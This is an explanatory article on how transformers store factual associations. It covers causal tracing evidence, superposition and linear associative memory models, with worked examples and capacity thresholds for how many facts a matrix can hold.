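# Linear models of how transformers store facts, and their limits

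## How a transformer recalls a fact, and what the simplified models assume

Large language models complete many factual sentences correctly without looking anything up. For example, given "The capital of France is", they continue with "Paris". The information must be stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Interpretability researchers, who study how a trained network produces its outputs, often reason about this storage with a simplified mathematical model. In it, each entity (France, Paris) has a fixed direction in a space of many dimensions, the directions of different entities are nearly at right angles, and a matrix turns the direction for France into the direction for Paris. This simplified model is easy enough to prove theorems about, and researchers have used it to draw conclusions about how many facts a language model can hold, which mistakes it will make,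 how training proceeds and how to edit a single fact. Real transformers satisfy its assumptions only in part, so these conclusions may not apply to them.

### One prompt, from tokens to answer

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) uses "The capital of France is" as its example of factual recall, and this text typically becomes five tokens. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject (France), relation (capital of) and object or attribute (Paris).

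The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of d numbers, where d ranges from several hundred to many thousands. The resulting five vectors, one per position, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two vectors, a and m, to each vector x, so x becomes x + a + m. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state.

The term a comes from attention. A layer has several attention heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, then uses them to form a weighted sum of linearly transformed copies of the vectors there. Information passes between positions only through attention. The term m comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Leaving out constants and normalisation, m = W₂ σ(W₁(x + a)), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative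 numbers to zero.

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the vector at the final position ("is") with every token's unembedding vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and "Paris" gets the highest one. The vector at the final position started as the embedding of "is", so all its information about France must have come through attention.

### What interventions on trained models found

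To find where the fact comes in, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's embeddings, which damaged the prediction. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the normal run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 of those points. At that token, MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

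Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take a vector that encodes the subject and output properties of that subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the final position. They also proposed reading the matrix W₂ as a linear associative memory, which maps each key (here a vector for the subject) to a value (a vector that yields the answer). These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention heads. The proposal connects the simplified models to pretrained ones.

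In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a transformer retrieves the right property of a subject. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they blocked attention from the final position to chosen earlier positions. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words cut it by 35–45%, with the effect at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

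They then scored the vector at the subject's last token against the vocabulary, as if it had already reached the final layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. During extraction, the output of some attention sublayer at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token in 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting the answer rather than just passing it along.

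In this account of the France prompt, early and middle MLPs add many attributes to the vector above "France". The words "capital of" influence the vector above "is", and an attention head at that position extracts "Paris" from the attributes above "France". But attention can store facts too. In about 30% of the extractions in GPT-2, the weights of some attention head themselves encoded the link from subject to attribute.

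Later work has kept this outline but found that the details vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, tested 17 models and found the early-MLP pattern in GPT and most LLaMA models, but reported that early attention contributes more than the MLPs in Qwen models. The evidence that it contributes more is mixed. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layers with the most concentrated effect reduced that effect by 8%, while severing the corresponding MLP layers reduced it by 84%. Choe and colleagues attribute the gap to attention having other routes around a blocked layer. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including Qwen, and found the early MLP site in all of them, with early attention only a secondary contributor in Qwen and in a model initialised from it.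 It seems safer to say that Qwen models use early attention as well as MLPs.

A more serious correction is that a fact does not seem to sit in one place. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for minimal sets of layers that suffice to process the subject, meaning that no layer can be dropped from the set. Over 2,000 prompts per model, these sets averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a step. A third of the sets in LLaMA, and over three quarters in Qwen, skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of prompts, a second set of layers also worked, though nobody knows whether the model uses these alternatives in normal operation. Peter Hase and colleagues had already found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), that the layer identified by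 causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, summarise recent work as showing several mechanisms, at the subject, relation and final positions, whose contributions add up. A theory in which one matrix holds the fact therefore describes, at best, the joint effect of several layers.

### Features as directions

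The simplified models also need a claim about what the vectors encode. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents features, meaning properties of its input, as directions in the space of hidden states. In the formulation of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and an input in which the features have strengths z₁, z₂ and so on produces the vector z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

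Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that people often conflate two claims. Linear representation means that the hidden state is such a sum. Linear accessibility means that each feature i has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the hidden state gives the feature's strength. Linear representation can hold even when no dot product recovers the strengths accurately.

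Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. The weak version has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that no result could refute it, because its defenders can always reply that a feature that fails the test is not one of the linear ones. They ask researchers who claim that a feature is linear to name the model, layer, feature and set of test inputs. They also ask them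 to say whether they mean that a probe can read the feature or that the model uses it, because the first does not imply the second.

Two vectors are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, which makes their dot product zero. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model deals with far more than d entities. Many more directions fit if they only have to be nearly orthogonal, with cosines close to zero. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for d = 4,096, and the number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below a small fixed bound can grow exponentially with d. Superposition means holding more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

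A two-dimensional example shows both the benefit and the drawback of storing more features than dimensions. Five features can be represented by arrows of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. If a single feature is active, the hidden state is its arrow. The dot product of the hidden state with that arrow is 1, with each neighbouring arrow 0.31, and with each of the two far arrows −0.81. A cut-off at 0.5 picks out the right feature, so two dimensions can hold five features. If two features that are not neighbours are active, the hidden state is the sum of their arrows. Its dot product is 0.19 with each of the two active arrows and 0.62 with the arrow between them, whose feature is absent. The same cut-off then misses both active features and picks out the absent one.

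So superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues saw this when they trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. It arranged all five in the pentagon when each feature was absent 90% of the time.

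Garg and colleagues bound the number of dimensions needed to represent m features when at most k are active at once. About k² log m dimensions are enough to read all the features with dot products, and not many fewer will do. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k). They also show that the overlap between one feature's direction and another feature's probe vector has to be small, but the feature directions themselves need not be near-orthogonal. This is a weaker requirement than the one in most informal accounts.

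### The assumptions, and why theorists make them

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, model the whole process in a simple setting. Their one-layer transformer reads a sequence containing one subject token, one relation token and random noise tokens, and it must output the matching answer. Attention picks out the two relevant tokens, and either the MLP or the attention matrices store the facts. Models like this make some or all of the following assumptions.

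- Embeddings are fixed, and either random or exactly orthogonal. Random vectors have overlaps that standard probability bounds keep small, and orthogonal vectors have none, so theorists can control the errors. Nichani and colleagues add that embeddings serve the whole network, which leaves a single memory unable to reshape them for its own task.
- The memory is a linear map. Its output is then a sum with one term per stored fact, most simply when the matrix is itself a sum of outer products, and theorists can work out the error term by term.
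- The query arrives clean, carrying the subject (or the subject and relation) and nothing else. This separates the problem of storing facts from the problem of finding the right words in a sentence. In GPT-2 XL the subject's vector shifts with the text before it, and Meng and colleagues had to average over 50 random prefixes to get a usable key.
- Facts are unrelated to one another. If every answer is an independent random draw, no memory can save space by exploiting patterns, which lets theorists prove lower bounds by counting bits. Real facts have patterns: a country's capital says a good deal about its language and continent.
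- The theorist may set the weights by hand. Writing down weights that work proves that an architecture can hold the facts, without any analysis of whether training would find them.
- A relation acts as an affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, so that one map for "capital of" takes every country to its capital. This reduces a whole relation to one object that researchers can estimate from a few examples in a trained model, as Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain.

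Some of these assumptions conflict, so different results rely on different subsets of them. If embeddings are random and facts are unrelated, a map fitted to twenty countries and their capitals would not help predict the capital of a twenty-first. An affine relation that works on new subjects needs structure in the vectors, which the assumption of random embeddings rules out.

Before applying a conclusion from one of these models to a real transformer, a reader has to identify the assumptions its derivation uses and check each of them in that transformer. For example, one conclusion is that changing what a model stores about France won't change what it recalls about Germany, because their vectors are nearly orthogonal. This requires a small overlap between the two keys, a linear memory and a clean query. Evidence that facts are related, that weights aren't set by hand or that a relation isn't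 affine doesn't count against it, because the derivation doesn't use those assumptions. The relevant checks are the cosine between the France and Germany keys at the edited layer, how much those keys change with the surrounding sentence, and whether other layers also supply the fact.

A conclusion can also be too pessimistic when an assumption behind it doesn't hold. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that embeddings are fixed and lets them encode the facts, and a much smaller MLP is then enough.

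## Storing facts in a single matrix, step by step

The simplest of these models stores every fact in one linear associative memory, a matrix W with a key vector k for each subject and a value vector v for each answer. To recall a fact, the model multiplies W by the subject's key, takes the dot product of the result with each candidate answer's value, and returns the candidate with the largest dot product. Neural network researchers studied such memories decades before anyone applied them to language models.

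### The outer-product rule

The easiest way to write facts into a matrix uses outer products. The outer product vkᵀ is a table of numbers whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number in v times the b-th number in k. The rule is to compute one such table per fact and add them all up:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, proposed this as a general memory design. Each memory element connects one component of the key to one component of the stored item, and accumulates the product of the two. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, came to the same rule from neuroscience. In Anderson's model, one group of neurons projects to another, and the connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities. Many authors call this the Hebbian rule because it resembles an earlier proposal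 by the psychologist Donald Hebb.

Each fact adds something to almost every entry of W, so no entry belongs to a single fact. Kohonen showed how much redundancy this creates by simulating a memory with 4,000 randomly placed elements instead of the 19,600 in a complete matrix. The memory stored two images of 140 points each and, given a fragment of either, still reproduced most of the rest.

### Signal and crosstalk

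Multiplying W by the key of fact i gives

W kᵢ = (kᵢ·kᵢ) vᵢ + the sum of (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ over all other facts j

The first term is the signal, which is the right value multiplied by the squared length of its key. The other terms are what Kohonen called crosstalk. They add every other stored value to the output, each in proportion to the overlap between its key and the query.

If the keys all have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other, every overlap between different keys is zero and W kᵢ is exactly vᵢ. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which applied the idea to networks that generate images, describes this case as an error-free memory. But d dimensions allow only d orthogonal keys, so such a memory holds at most d facts, although a d × d matrix has d² entries. If the keys are only nearly orthogonal, the matrix can store more than d facts, with some crosstalk. With random embeddings,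 the same rule can store close to d² facts, up to logarithmic factors.

The crosstalk matters only if it changes which candidate scores highest. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, write out the scores for a memory in which every fact has its own answer. If all vectors have length 1, the right answer scores 1 plus some crosstalk. The score of a wrong candidate c has three parts:

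- the overlap between c's value and the right value, which is there even without crosstalk;
- the overlap between c's own key and the query;
- for each remaining fact, the product of two overlaps, one between keys and one between values.

For random vectors in d dimensions, each of the first two parts is about 1/√d in size and each product in the third is about 1/d. A single unrelated fact therefore does little harm, though many together can. A fact about a similar subject can do a lot of harm on its own, because a subject whose key has a cosine of 0.8 with the query adds 0.8 to the score of its own answer. The model therefore predicts that a wrong answer will often be the right answer for a similar subject.

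### Three facts in two dimensions

An example small enough to work by hand has three countries and their capitals, with made-up vectors of two numbers each. The keys are (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for Japan and (0.6, 0.8) for South Korea. The values are (1, 0) for Paris, (0, 1) for Tokyo and (−1, 0) for Seoul. The three outer products, written row by row, are [[1, 0], [0, 0]], [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and [[−0.6, −0.8], [0, 0]], and their sum is

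W = [[0.4, −0.8], [0, 1]]

For France, W gives (0.4, 0), and Paris has the highest score, 0.4. For Japan, it gives (−0.8, 1), and Tokyo scores 1 to Seoul's 0.8. For South Korea, it gives (−0.4, 0.8), so Tokyo scores 0.8 to Seoul's 0.4, and the memory wrongly returns Tokyo.

For the South Korea query, Seoul gets a signal of 1 from its own fact. Crosstalk from the France fact reduces this to 0.4, because the keys of France and South Korea overlap by 0.6 and the values of Paris and Seoul point in opposite directions. Tokyo gets 0.8 from the overlap between the keys of Japan and South Korea, so the matrix returns Tokyo. Without the France fact, Seoul would have scored higher, 1 to 0.8. A researcher who saw only the wrong answer would probably attribute it to the similarity between Japan and South Korea and miss the effect of the France fact.

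A different 2 × 2 matrix, [[1, −4], [−5, 5]], answers all three queries correctly. South Korea's key is 0.6 times France's key plus 0.8 times Japan's, so for any matrix the output for South Korea is the same mixture of the other two outputs. If a matrix returns Paris and Tokyo exactly, its output for South Korea must be (0.6, 0.8), which is far from Seoul. No matrix can return all three values exactly, but the right answer only has to score highest. The new matrix returns (1, −5) for France, so Paris scores 1 and Tokyo scores −5. In the output for South Korea, that −5 is multiplied by 0.6, and the resulting −3 cancels most of the 4 that Tokyo gets from Japan's part of the key. Tokyo ends up with a score of 1 and Seoul with 2.6.

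A more common improvement on the outer-product rule is to choose the W that minimises the total squared distance between each output W kⱼ and its value vⱼ. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* traces this method back to Kohonen. If no key is a weighted sum of the others, the least-squares matrix returns every value exactly, with no crosstalk, even when the keys overlap. In this example, one key is a weighted sum of the others, and the least-squares matrix, [[0.52, −0.64], [−0.24, 0.68]], also gets South Korea wrong. The table shows the scores of Paris, Tokyo and Seoul, in that order, with the winner in bold.

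| Query | Outer-product rule | Least squares | [[1, −4], [−5, 5]] |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | **0.4**, 0, −0.4 | **0.52**, −0.24, −0.52 | **1**, −5, −1 |
| Japan | −0.8, **1**, 0.8 | −0.64, **0.68**, 0.64 | −4, **5**, 4 |
| South Korea | −0.4, **0.8**, 0.4 | −0.2, **0.4**, 0.2 | −2.6, 1, **2.6** |

Least squares lowers the total squared error from 2.0 to 1.6. The third matrix has an error of at least about 2.0 however it is scaled, but it is the only one of the three that gives no wrong answers. A matrix that reproduces the stored values well may therefore be poor at ranking the right answer first, and vice versa.

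Anderson had derived the outer-product rule as the one that gives the most signal for a given amount of noise. That derivation doesn't conflict with the example, because it assumes that the stored patterns are uncorrelated, and the three keys in the example are correlated. But even for random keys and values, Barnfield and colleagues show that the rule needs about four times as many matrix entries as the best matrix to get every query right.

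The third matrix is better, but it depends more on the query being clean, because it works by cancelling large numbers against each other. If the query for Japan also contains a quarter of France's key, making it (0.25, 1), the third matrix scores Tokyo and Seoul equally, at 3.75 each. The outer-product matrix still scores Tokyo higher, at 1 to Seoul's 0.7.

### Where the matrix would sit in a transformer

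Meng and colleagues treat the MLP's second matrix as such a memory. The key is the list of activations inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity, at the subject's last token, rather than the hidden state there. The value is the MLP's output. In GPT-2 XL the key has 6,400 numbers and the value 1,600, so the limit for orthogonal keys would be 6,400 facts per layer. Meng and colleagues distinguish this view from that of Mor Geva and others, who proposed in 2021 that each neuron in the MLP is a separate memory entry. In the linear view, a key is a pattern over all the neurons, so each neuron takes part in many facts. Meng and colleagues derive their editing formula by assuming that the trained matrix is roughly the least-squares solution. That assumption may not hold, since, as the three-capitals example shows, a matrix can answer every query correctly and still be far from that solution.

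Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to a transformer's weight matrices in general in *Birth of a Transformer*. They observed that a transformer often uses a matrix only through scores of the form vᵀWk. In the last step of a prediction, k is an input embedding and v is an unembedding. In attention, the two vectors belong to the token being updated and a token it may attend to. The same kind of memory can therefore store more than facts. For example, an attention matrix that pairs each position with the one before it makes a head attend to the previous token.

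Their version of the rule is also more general, because it allows a weight αᵢⱼ on every pair of key i and value j:

W = the sum of αᵢⱼ vⱼkᵢᵀ over all pairs i, j

The plain outer-product rule sets the weight to 1 for true pairs and 0 for all others. The matrix [[1, −4], [−5, 5]] also fits the general form, with weights of 1 for France and Paris, −5 for France and Tokyo, −4 for Japan and Paris, and 5 for Japan and Tokyo. Bietti and colleagues prove that if the embeddings stay fixed, gradient descent on the usual training loss always gives a matrix of this form, plus a remnant of the random starting weights. Each step adds the outer product for the right answer and subtracts those for wrong answers, each in proportion to the probability the model gives it. A trained memory therefore contains negative terms that the plain rule lacks. Nichani and colleagues note that the plain rule corresponds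 to a single training step on a simpler loss, which falls as the right answer's score rises and does not depend on the other candidates' scores.

Besides the MLP, an attention head can also store facts in its value and output matrices, which it applies to the vectors it attends to. If a head at the end of the prompt attends to "France", it multiplies the vector for "France" by these matrices and adds the result to the vector at the final position. If that result is close to the value for Paris, the head has recalled the fact without any MLP.

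In either place the input is rarely a single key, because a hidden state is a sum of many vectors. A linear memory acts on each vector separately and returns the sum of the results, so the irrelevant vectors add noise. Bietti and colleagues found that trained memories often learn to respond to one vector and filter out the rest. They also point out that the memory's output for the sum of two keys is always the sum of its outputs for each, so it can't assign a new, unrelated value to the combination. This is a serious limitation for storing facts, because a fact belongs to a combination of a subject and a relation.

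### Recalling a fact from a sequence

The synthetic task of Nichani and colleagues includes this problem. Each sequence has a subject and a relation at random positions among noise tokens, followed by an end marker. Every subject–relation pair has one answer, and no two relations share an answer, as with capitals and presidents.

The first solution uses attention alone, in two steps. Each head handles a group of subject and relation tokens. The matrices that set its attention weights form an associative memory that maps the end marker to the sum of the group's embeddings, so tokens in the group get a high attention score and noise tokens get a score near zero. If none of a head's tokens appear in the input, the head attends to the end marker, which contributes nothing to the output.

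In the second step, the value and output matrices of each head act as another outer-product memory. The stored value for a subject is the sum of all that subject's answers, and the stored value for a relation is the sum of all answers to that relation. Suppose the model stores the capitals and currencies of France and Japan. When the prompt asks for the capital of France, one head returns Paris plus euro, and another returns Paris plus Tokyo. The model adds the two outputs, so Paris scores 2, euro and Tokyo score 1 each, and yen scores 0. The sum picks out the one answer that both sets share, even though no single memory stores the combination of France and "capital of".

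Random embeddings make these scores inexact. Nichani and colleagues prove that, if the vectors and heads are large enough, each head's scores stay within 0.2 of the ideal 1 or 0. The right answer then gets at least 1.6 and any other answer gets at most 1.4.

This solution depends on the answer sets being disjoint, but many real relations share answers. Karl Marx was born in Trier and died in London. If the question is where he was born, the subject head would return both cities, and the relation head would return every birthplace it stores, including London, where Alan Turing was born. Trier and London would tie at 2. A transformer that recalls facts only by adding up such sets should therefore confuse places of birth and death far more often than capitals and currencies. Researchers could test this on a real model.

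In the second solution, attention passes on the subject and relation embeddings unchanged, and an MLP maps their sum to the answer. Since the MLP is nonlinear, it can store a separate answer for each subject-relation pair, and a shared answer no longer causes a tie.

Nichani and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers on a version of the task with 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, for a total of 1,024 facts. Models with many attention parameters and few MLP parameters reached nearly 100% accuracy. So did models with the opposite mix, provided that attention was large enough to pick out the right tokens. In this setting, it is therefore impossible to tell from a model's accuracy which of its matrices hold the facts.

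## Counting how many facts a matrix can hold

Random keys let a matrix hold more than d facts, but they cause some crosstalk between facts. The worst case limits how many more it can hold, because a single wrong answer that scores higher than the right one is enough to cause an error.

Nichani and colleagues gave a first estimate for n facts with n different answers. They drew all keys and values at random from vectors of length 1 and built W with the outer-product rule. They proved that W very probably returns all n answers correctly if d² is at least n times a power of log n (natural logarithms throughout). The figure of close to d² facts comes from this result.

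The proof uses the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of one competitor. Over the random draws, the margin averages 1, with a variance of about 2/d + 2n/d². There are almost n² margins, and all must be positive. Nichani and colleagues control them with a general-purpose bound on rare events, which leads to the condition d² ≥ C n (log n)⁴ for some large constant C. Even with C = 1, this would guarantee only about 600 facts in 1,024 dimensions, fewer than orthogonal keys can store. The theorem therefore shows how capacity grows, but it can't be used to estimate the capacity of a particular matrix. In their experiments, trained linear memories did much better, needing d² to grow only in proportion to n log n.

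### The exact threshold

A short calculation gives the constant as well. Suppose the memory receives the key of one fact. The right answer scores about 1. A competitor's score is mostly a sum of n crosstalk terms, each about 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, so it behaves like a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation √n/d. The largest of n such variables is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. The right answer wins if

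√(2 log n) · √n/d < 1, or d² > 2 n log n.

Barnfield and colleagues proved in 2026 that this is the exact threshold for large d when the keys and values are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. If d²/(n log n) stays above 2, the probability that some matrix recalls every fact tends to 1. If it stays below 2, that probability tends to 0, even if the designer can see all the keys and values before choosing the weights.

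To show that enough capacity exists above the threshold, Barnfield and colleagues start from the outer-product rule, which already gets the typical fact right there. A small share of facts end up with low or negative margins by chance. To correct these, they set aside a small fraction of the dimensions and store every fact in the rest. They then use the reserved dimensions to store the low-margin facts a second time, each with a weight that depends on how far its margin falls short. These facts are few enough that the second copies add little crosstalk.

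For the other direction, they treat each comparison between a right answer and a competitor as an inequality that W must satisfy. Below the threshold, they find positive weights with which the inequalities add up to 0 > 0, so no matrix can satisfy them all. The inequalities a > b, b > c and c > a contradict each other in the same way.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) reached the same number independently in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. The original problem is hard to analyse because all queries share one set of candidate answers, which makes their outcomes dependent. They replaced it with a decoupled problem, in which each query has its own fresh set of competing answers. A simple argument for this version explains why n log n should be compared with d². By symmetry, any fixed matrix answers one query correctly with probability 1/n, and all n queries with probability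 n⁻ⁿ, or e to the power −n log n. The matrix has d² entries that can be adjusted to overcome this low probability.

They calculated the constant with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but does not prove them. They later proved the result for the decoupled problem too, building on the approach of Barnfield and colleagues. Both problems have the same threshold, so sharing the candidates does not change how many facts a full matrix can hold, at least when d is large.

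### The numbers for 1,024 dimensions

For d = 1,024, the matrix has 1,048,576 entries. Solving 2 n log n = 1,048,576 gives n ≈ 48,600 facts, compared with 1,024 for orthogonal keys. For the outer-product rule, Barnfield and colleagues prove that the matrix recalls every fact when d²/(n log n) stays above 8, which allows about 13,750 facts. The 48,600 and 13,750 figures come from theorems about the limit of large d, so neither is guaranteed at d = 1,024.

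In fact, the formula for the best matrix is probably too pessimistic here. Giorlandino and colleagues measured the largest number of facts that trained memories could recall without error, for d between 24 and 512. It was always above the predicted number, and the gap closed slowly as d grew. Extrapolating to infinite d gave a critical value of n log n/d² of 0.50 ± 0.01, in agreement with the theory. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise threshold,

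d² ≈ n (2 log n − 3 log log n),

and a fit to their own simulations gave −2.97 for the coefficient they expect to be −3. For d = 1,024, this raises the estimate from 48,600 to about 70,000 facts. The conjecture leaves out smaller terms of unknown size, so 70,000 is only a rough figure.

The correction arises partly because √(2 log n) overstates the strongest competitor's score. For n = 48,600 it equals 4.65, while the largest of 48,600 standard Gaussian draws is typically about 4.2. Using a more accurate maximum in the calculation above accounts for one of the three log log n terms. The other two probably arise because the best matrix can also push the few strongest competitors down a little, which is easier than lifting the right answer above all of them.

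Nichani and colleagues show that any memory, linear or not, needs at least n log₂ n bits to recall n random facts perfectly when there are n possible answers. If each of the matrix's 1,048,576 entries has 16 bits, this bound would allow about 850,000 facts. At the threshold of 48,600 facts, the linear memory stores only 0.72 bits per entry. The limit therefore comes from requiring a linear map to rank the right answer first, not from having too few bits in the weights.

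For a non-square matrix, the same rough calculation uses the product of the two dimensions in place of d². For the 6,400 × 1,600 MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL, it gives about 400,000 facts per layer, compared with the 6,400 that orthogonal keys allow. Reaching that number would require random keys and a layer that did nothing except store facts, so it is not an estimate of how many facts GPT-2 XL stores.

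### Why the best matrix beats the outer-product rule

The constants 8 and 2 can be derived by measuring scores in units of the competitors' standard deviation, √n/d. The strongest competitor for a typical query then scores about √(2 log n). Under the outer-product rule, the right scores average d/√n, but crosstalk gives them a standard deviation of 1, so the lowest of n right scores falls about √(2 log n) below the average. To get every query right, the average has to be at least 2√(2 log n), half to exceed the strongest competitor and half to offset the effect of crosstalk on the lowest right score. Setting d/√n equal to this minimum and squaring gives d² = 8 n log n.

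The best matrix needs almost no allowance for right scores that happen to fall low. Giorlandino and colleagues trained memories with d = 150 and plotted the scores. The competitors' scores still followed a Gaussian curve, as they do under the outer-product rule. But the right scores varied much less than the competitors' and sat far enough into the upper tail to win. Their theory also predicts that, below the threshold, the right scores gather around a value just large enough to beat the strongest competitor. An average of √(2 log n) is then enough, which gives d² = 2 n log n.

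How much this matters depends on how many errors are acceptable. When d²/(n log n) is between 2 and 8, the outer-product rule still gets most facts right. In 1,024 dimensions, the Gaussian approximation predicts it will get about 2% of 25,000 facts wrong, and over a third of 48,600. So the rule starts to make occasional mistakes at 13,750 facts, but someone who needs only 98% accuracy could store nearly twice as many.

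The best matrix's extra capacity also makes its answers less robust, because a right answer that wins by a small margin is easy to overturn. Giorlandino and colleagues calculate how similar two randomly chosen working matrices are, ignoring their overall scale. As the number of facts approaches the threshold, the similarity approaches 1, so there is almost no freedom left in choosing the weights. A memory this full works only if its queries contain very little noise, so it would be surprising to find one in a real transformer, where a subject's key varies with the words around it. Whether training finds matrices close to the threshold at larger sizes is a separate question.

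### Shared answers, shortlists and low rank

All these numbers rest on the assumption that every fact has a different answer. In many real relations, facts share answers. For example, thousands of novels have "English" as their language. Nichani and colleagues warn that without this assumption the capacity may be as low as d.

Under the outer-product rule, if K novels are in English, the matrix contains the value for "English" multiplied by the sum of their K keys. The key of a French novel overlaps with this sum at random, by about √(K/d), which gives "English" a score of that size. With d = 1,024 and K = 1,000, the standard deviation of this unwanted score is about 1, as large as the score for the right answer. The memory would then return "English" for about one in six of the novels in other languages. These errors come from only 1,000 facts, although the same matrix could hold more than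 ten times as many if each had a different answer.

A better matrix can repair some of this damage, but not always. If there are only two possible answers, the choice between them depends on the difference between their scores, which is the dot product of the key with a single vector of d numbers. This is the same as sorting keys into two groups with one artificial neuron, and Giorlandino and colleagues note that the capacity of such a neuron is proportional to d. The matrix's other d² − d degrees of freedom don't increase that capacity. The claim that a matrix stores on the order of d² facts is therefore safest for relations with many possible answers, like "capital of", and weakest for relations with few, like "language" or "continent".

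The threshold also assumes top-1 retrieval, in which the right answer must score higher than every competitor. This makes sense for the last step before the model outputs a token, but an earlier layer may only have to place the answer among the stronger candidates, which later layers can then narrow down. Geva and colleagues' results for GPT-2 fit this, since attention in that model extracts the answer from many attributes in the subject's vector.

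In top-k retrieval, the right answer must have one of the k highest scores. Barnfield and colleagues analyse a version in which its score must exceed the average of the k highest competing scores. This guarantees it a place in the top k and is easier to work with mathematically. If k is a fixed fraction of all candidates, the logarithm disappears and the number of facts can grow in proportion to d². If k is 1% of the candidates, their formula gives a limit of about 0.123 d², or 129,000 facts in 1,024 dimensions. Below this limit, all but a vanishing share of the facts meet the requirement.

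The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, since 1% of 129,000 candidates is nearly 1,300. Barnfield and colleagues leave open what happens between this case and top-1 retrieval, when the list shrinks as a fraction of the candidates. Neither result shows how often the answer ranks in the top ten.

Rank is the third condition. A matrix has rank m if it passes its input through m dimensions, as the value and output matrices of an attention head do. Nichani and colleagues showed that the outer-product rule still works at rank m if md is at least n times a power of log n. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the critical value of n log n/d² is 0.50 at full rank. Halving the rank lowers it by only about a tenth, and at a quarter of the full rank it is still 0.31. The loss is small at first because the best low-rank memory keeps the directions in which the full matrix acts most strongly.

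For an attention head that passes through 64 of 1,024 dimensions, their formula gives about 11,700 facts. Such a head needs two matrices of 64 × 1,024 entries, so it has an eighth of the parameters of the full matrix and holds almost a quarter as many facts. Attention heads could therefore plausibly store a sizeable share of a model's facts, provided they aren't being used for something else. The proof that low-rank memories can reach these numbers covers the original problem, but the proof that they can't exceed them covers only the decoupled one, so the capacity of a low-rank memory with shared candidates could be higher.

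### Embeddings with unequal spread

The threshold also assumes that keys and values are isotropic, meaning they are spread evenly over all directions. In real models they aren't, but Giorlandino and colleagues point out that, for Gaussian embeddings, uneven spread doesn't change how many facts the best matrix can hold.

The argument takes only a few lines. Let Σₖ be the covariance matrix of the keys, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the variations are correlated, and let Σᵥ be the same for the values. Every Gaussian key can be written as k = Σₖ^½ k′, where k′ comes from an isotropic Gaussian distribution, and every value as v = Σᵥ^½ v′. The score of a candidate is then

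vᵀWk = v′ᵀ (Σᵥ^½ W Σₖ^½) k′.

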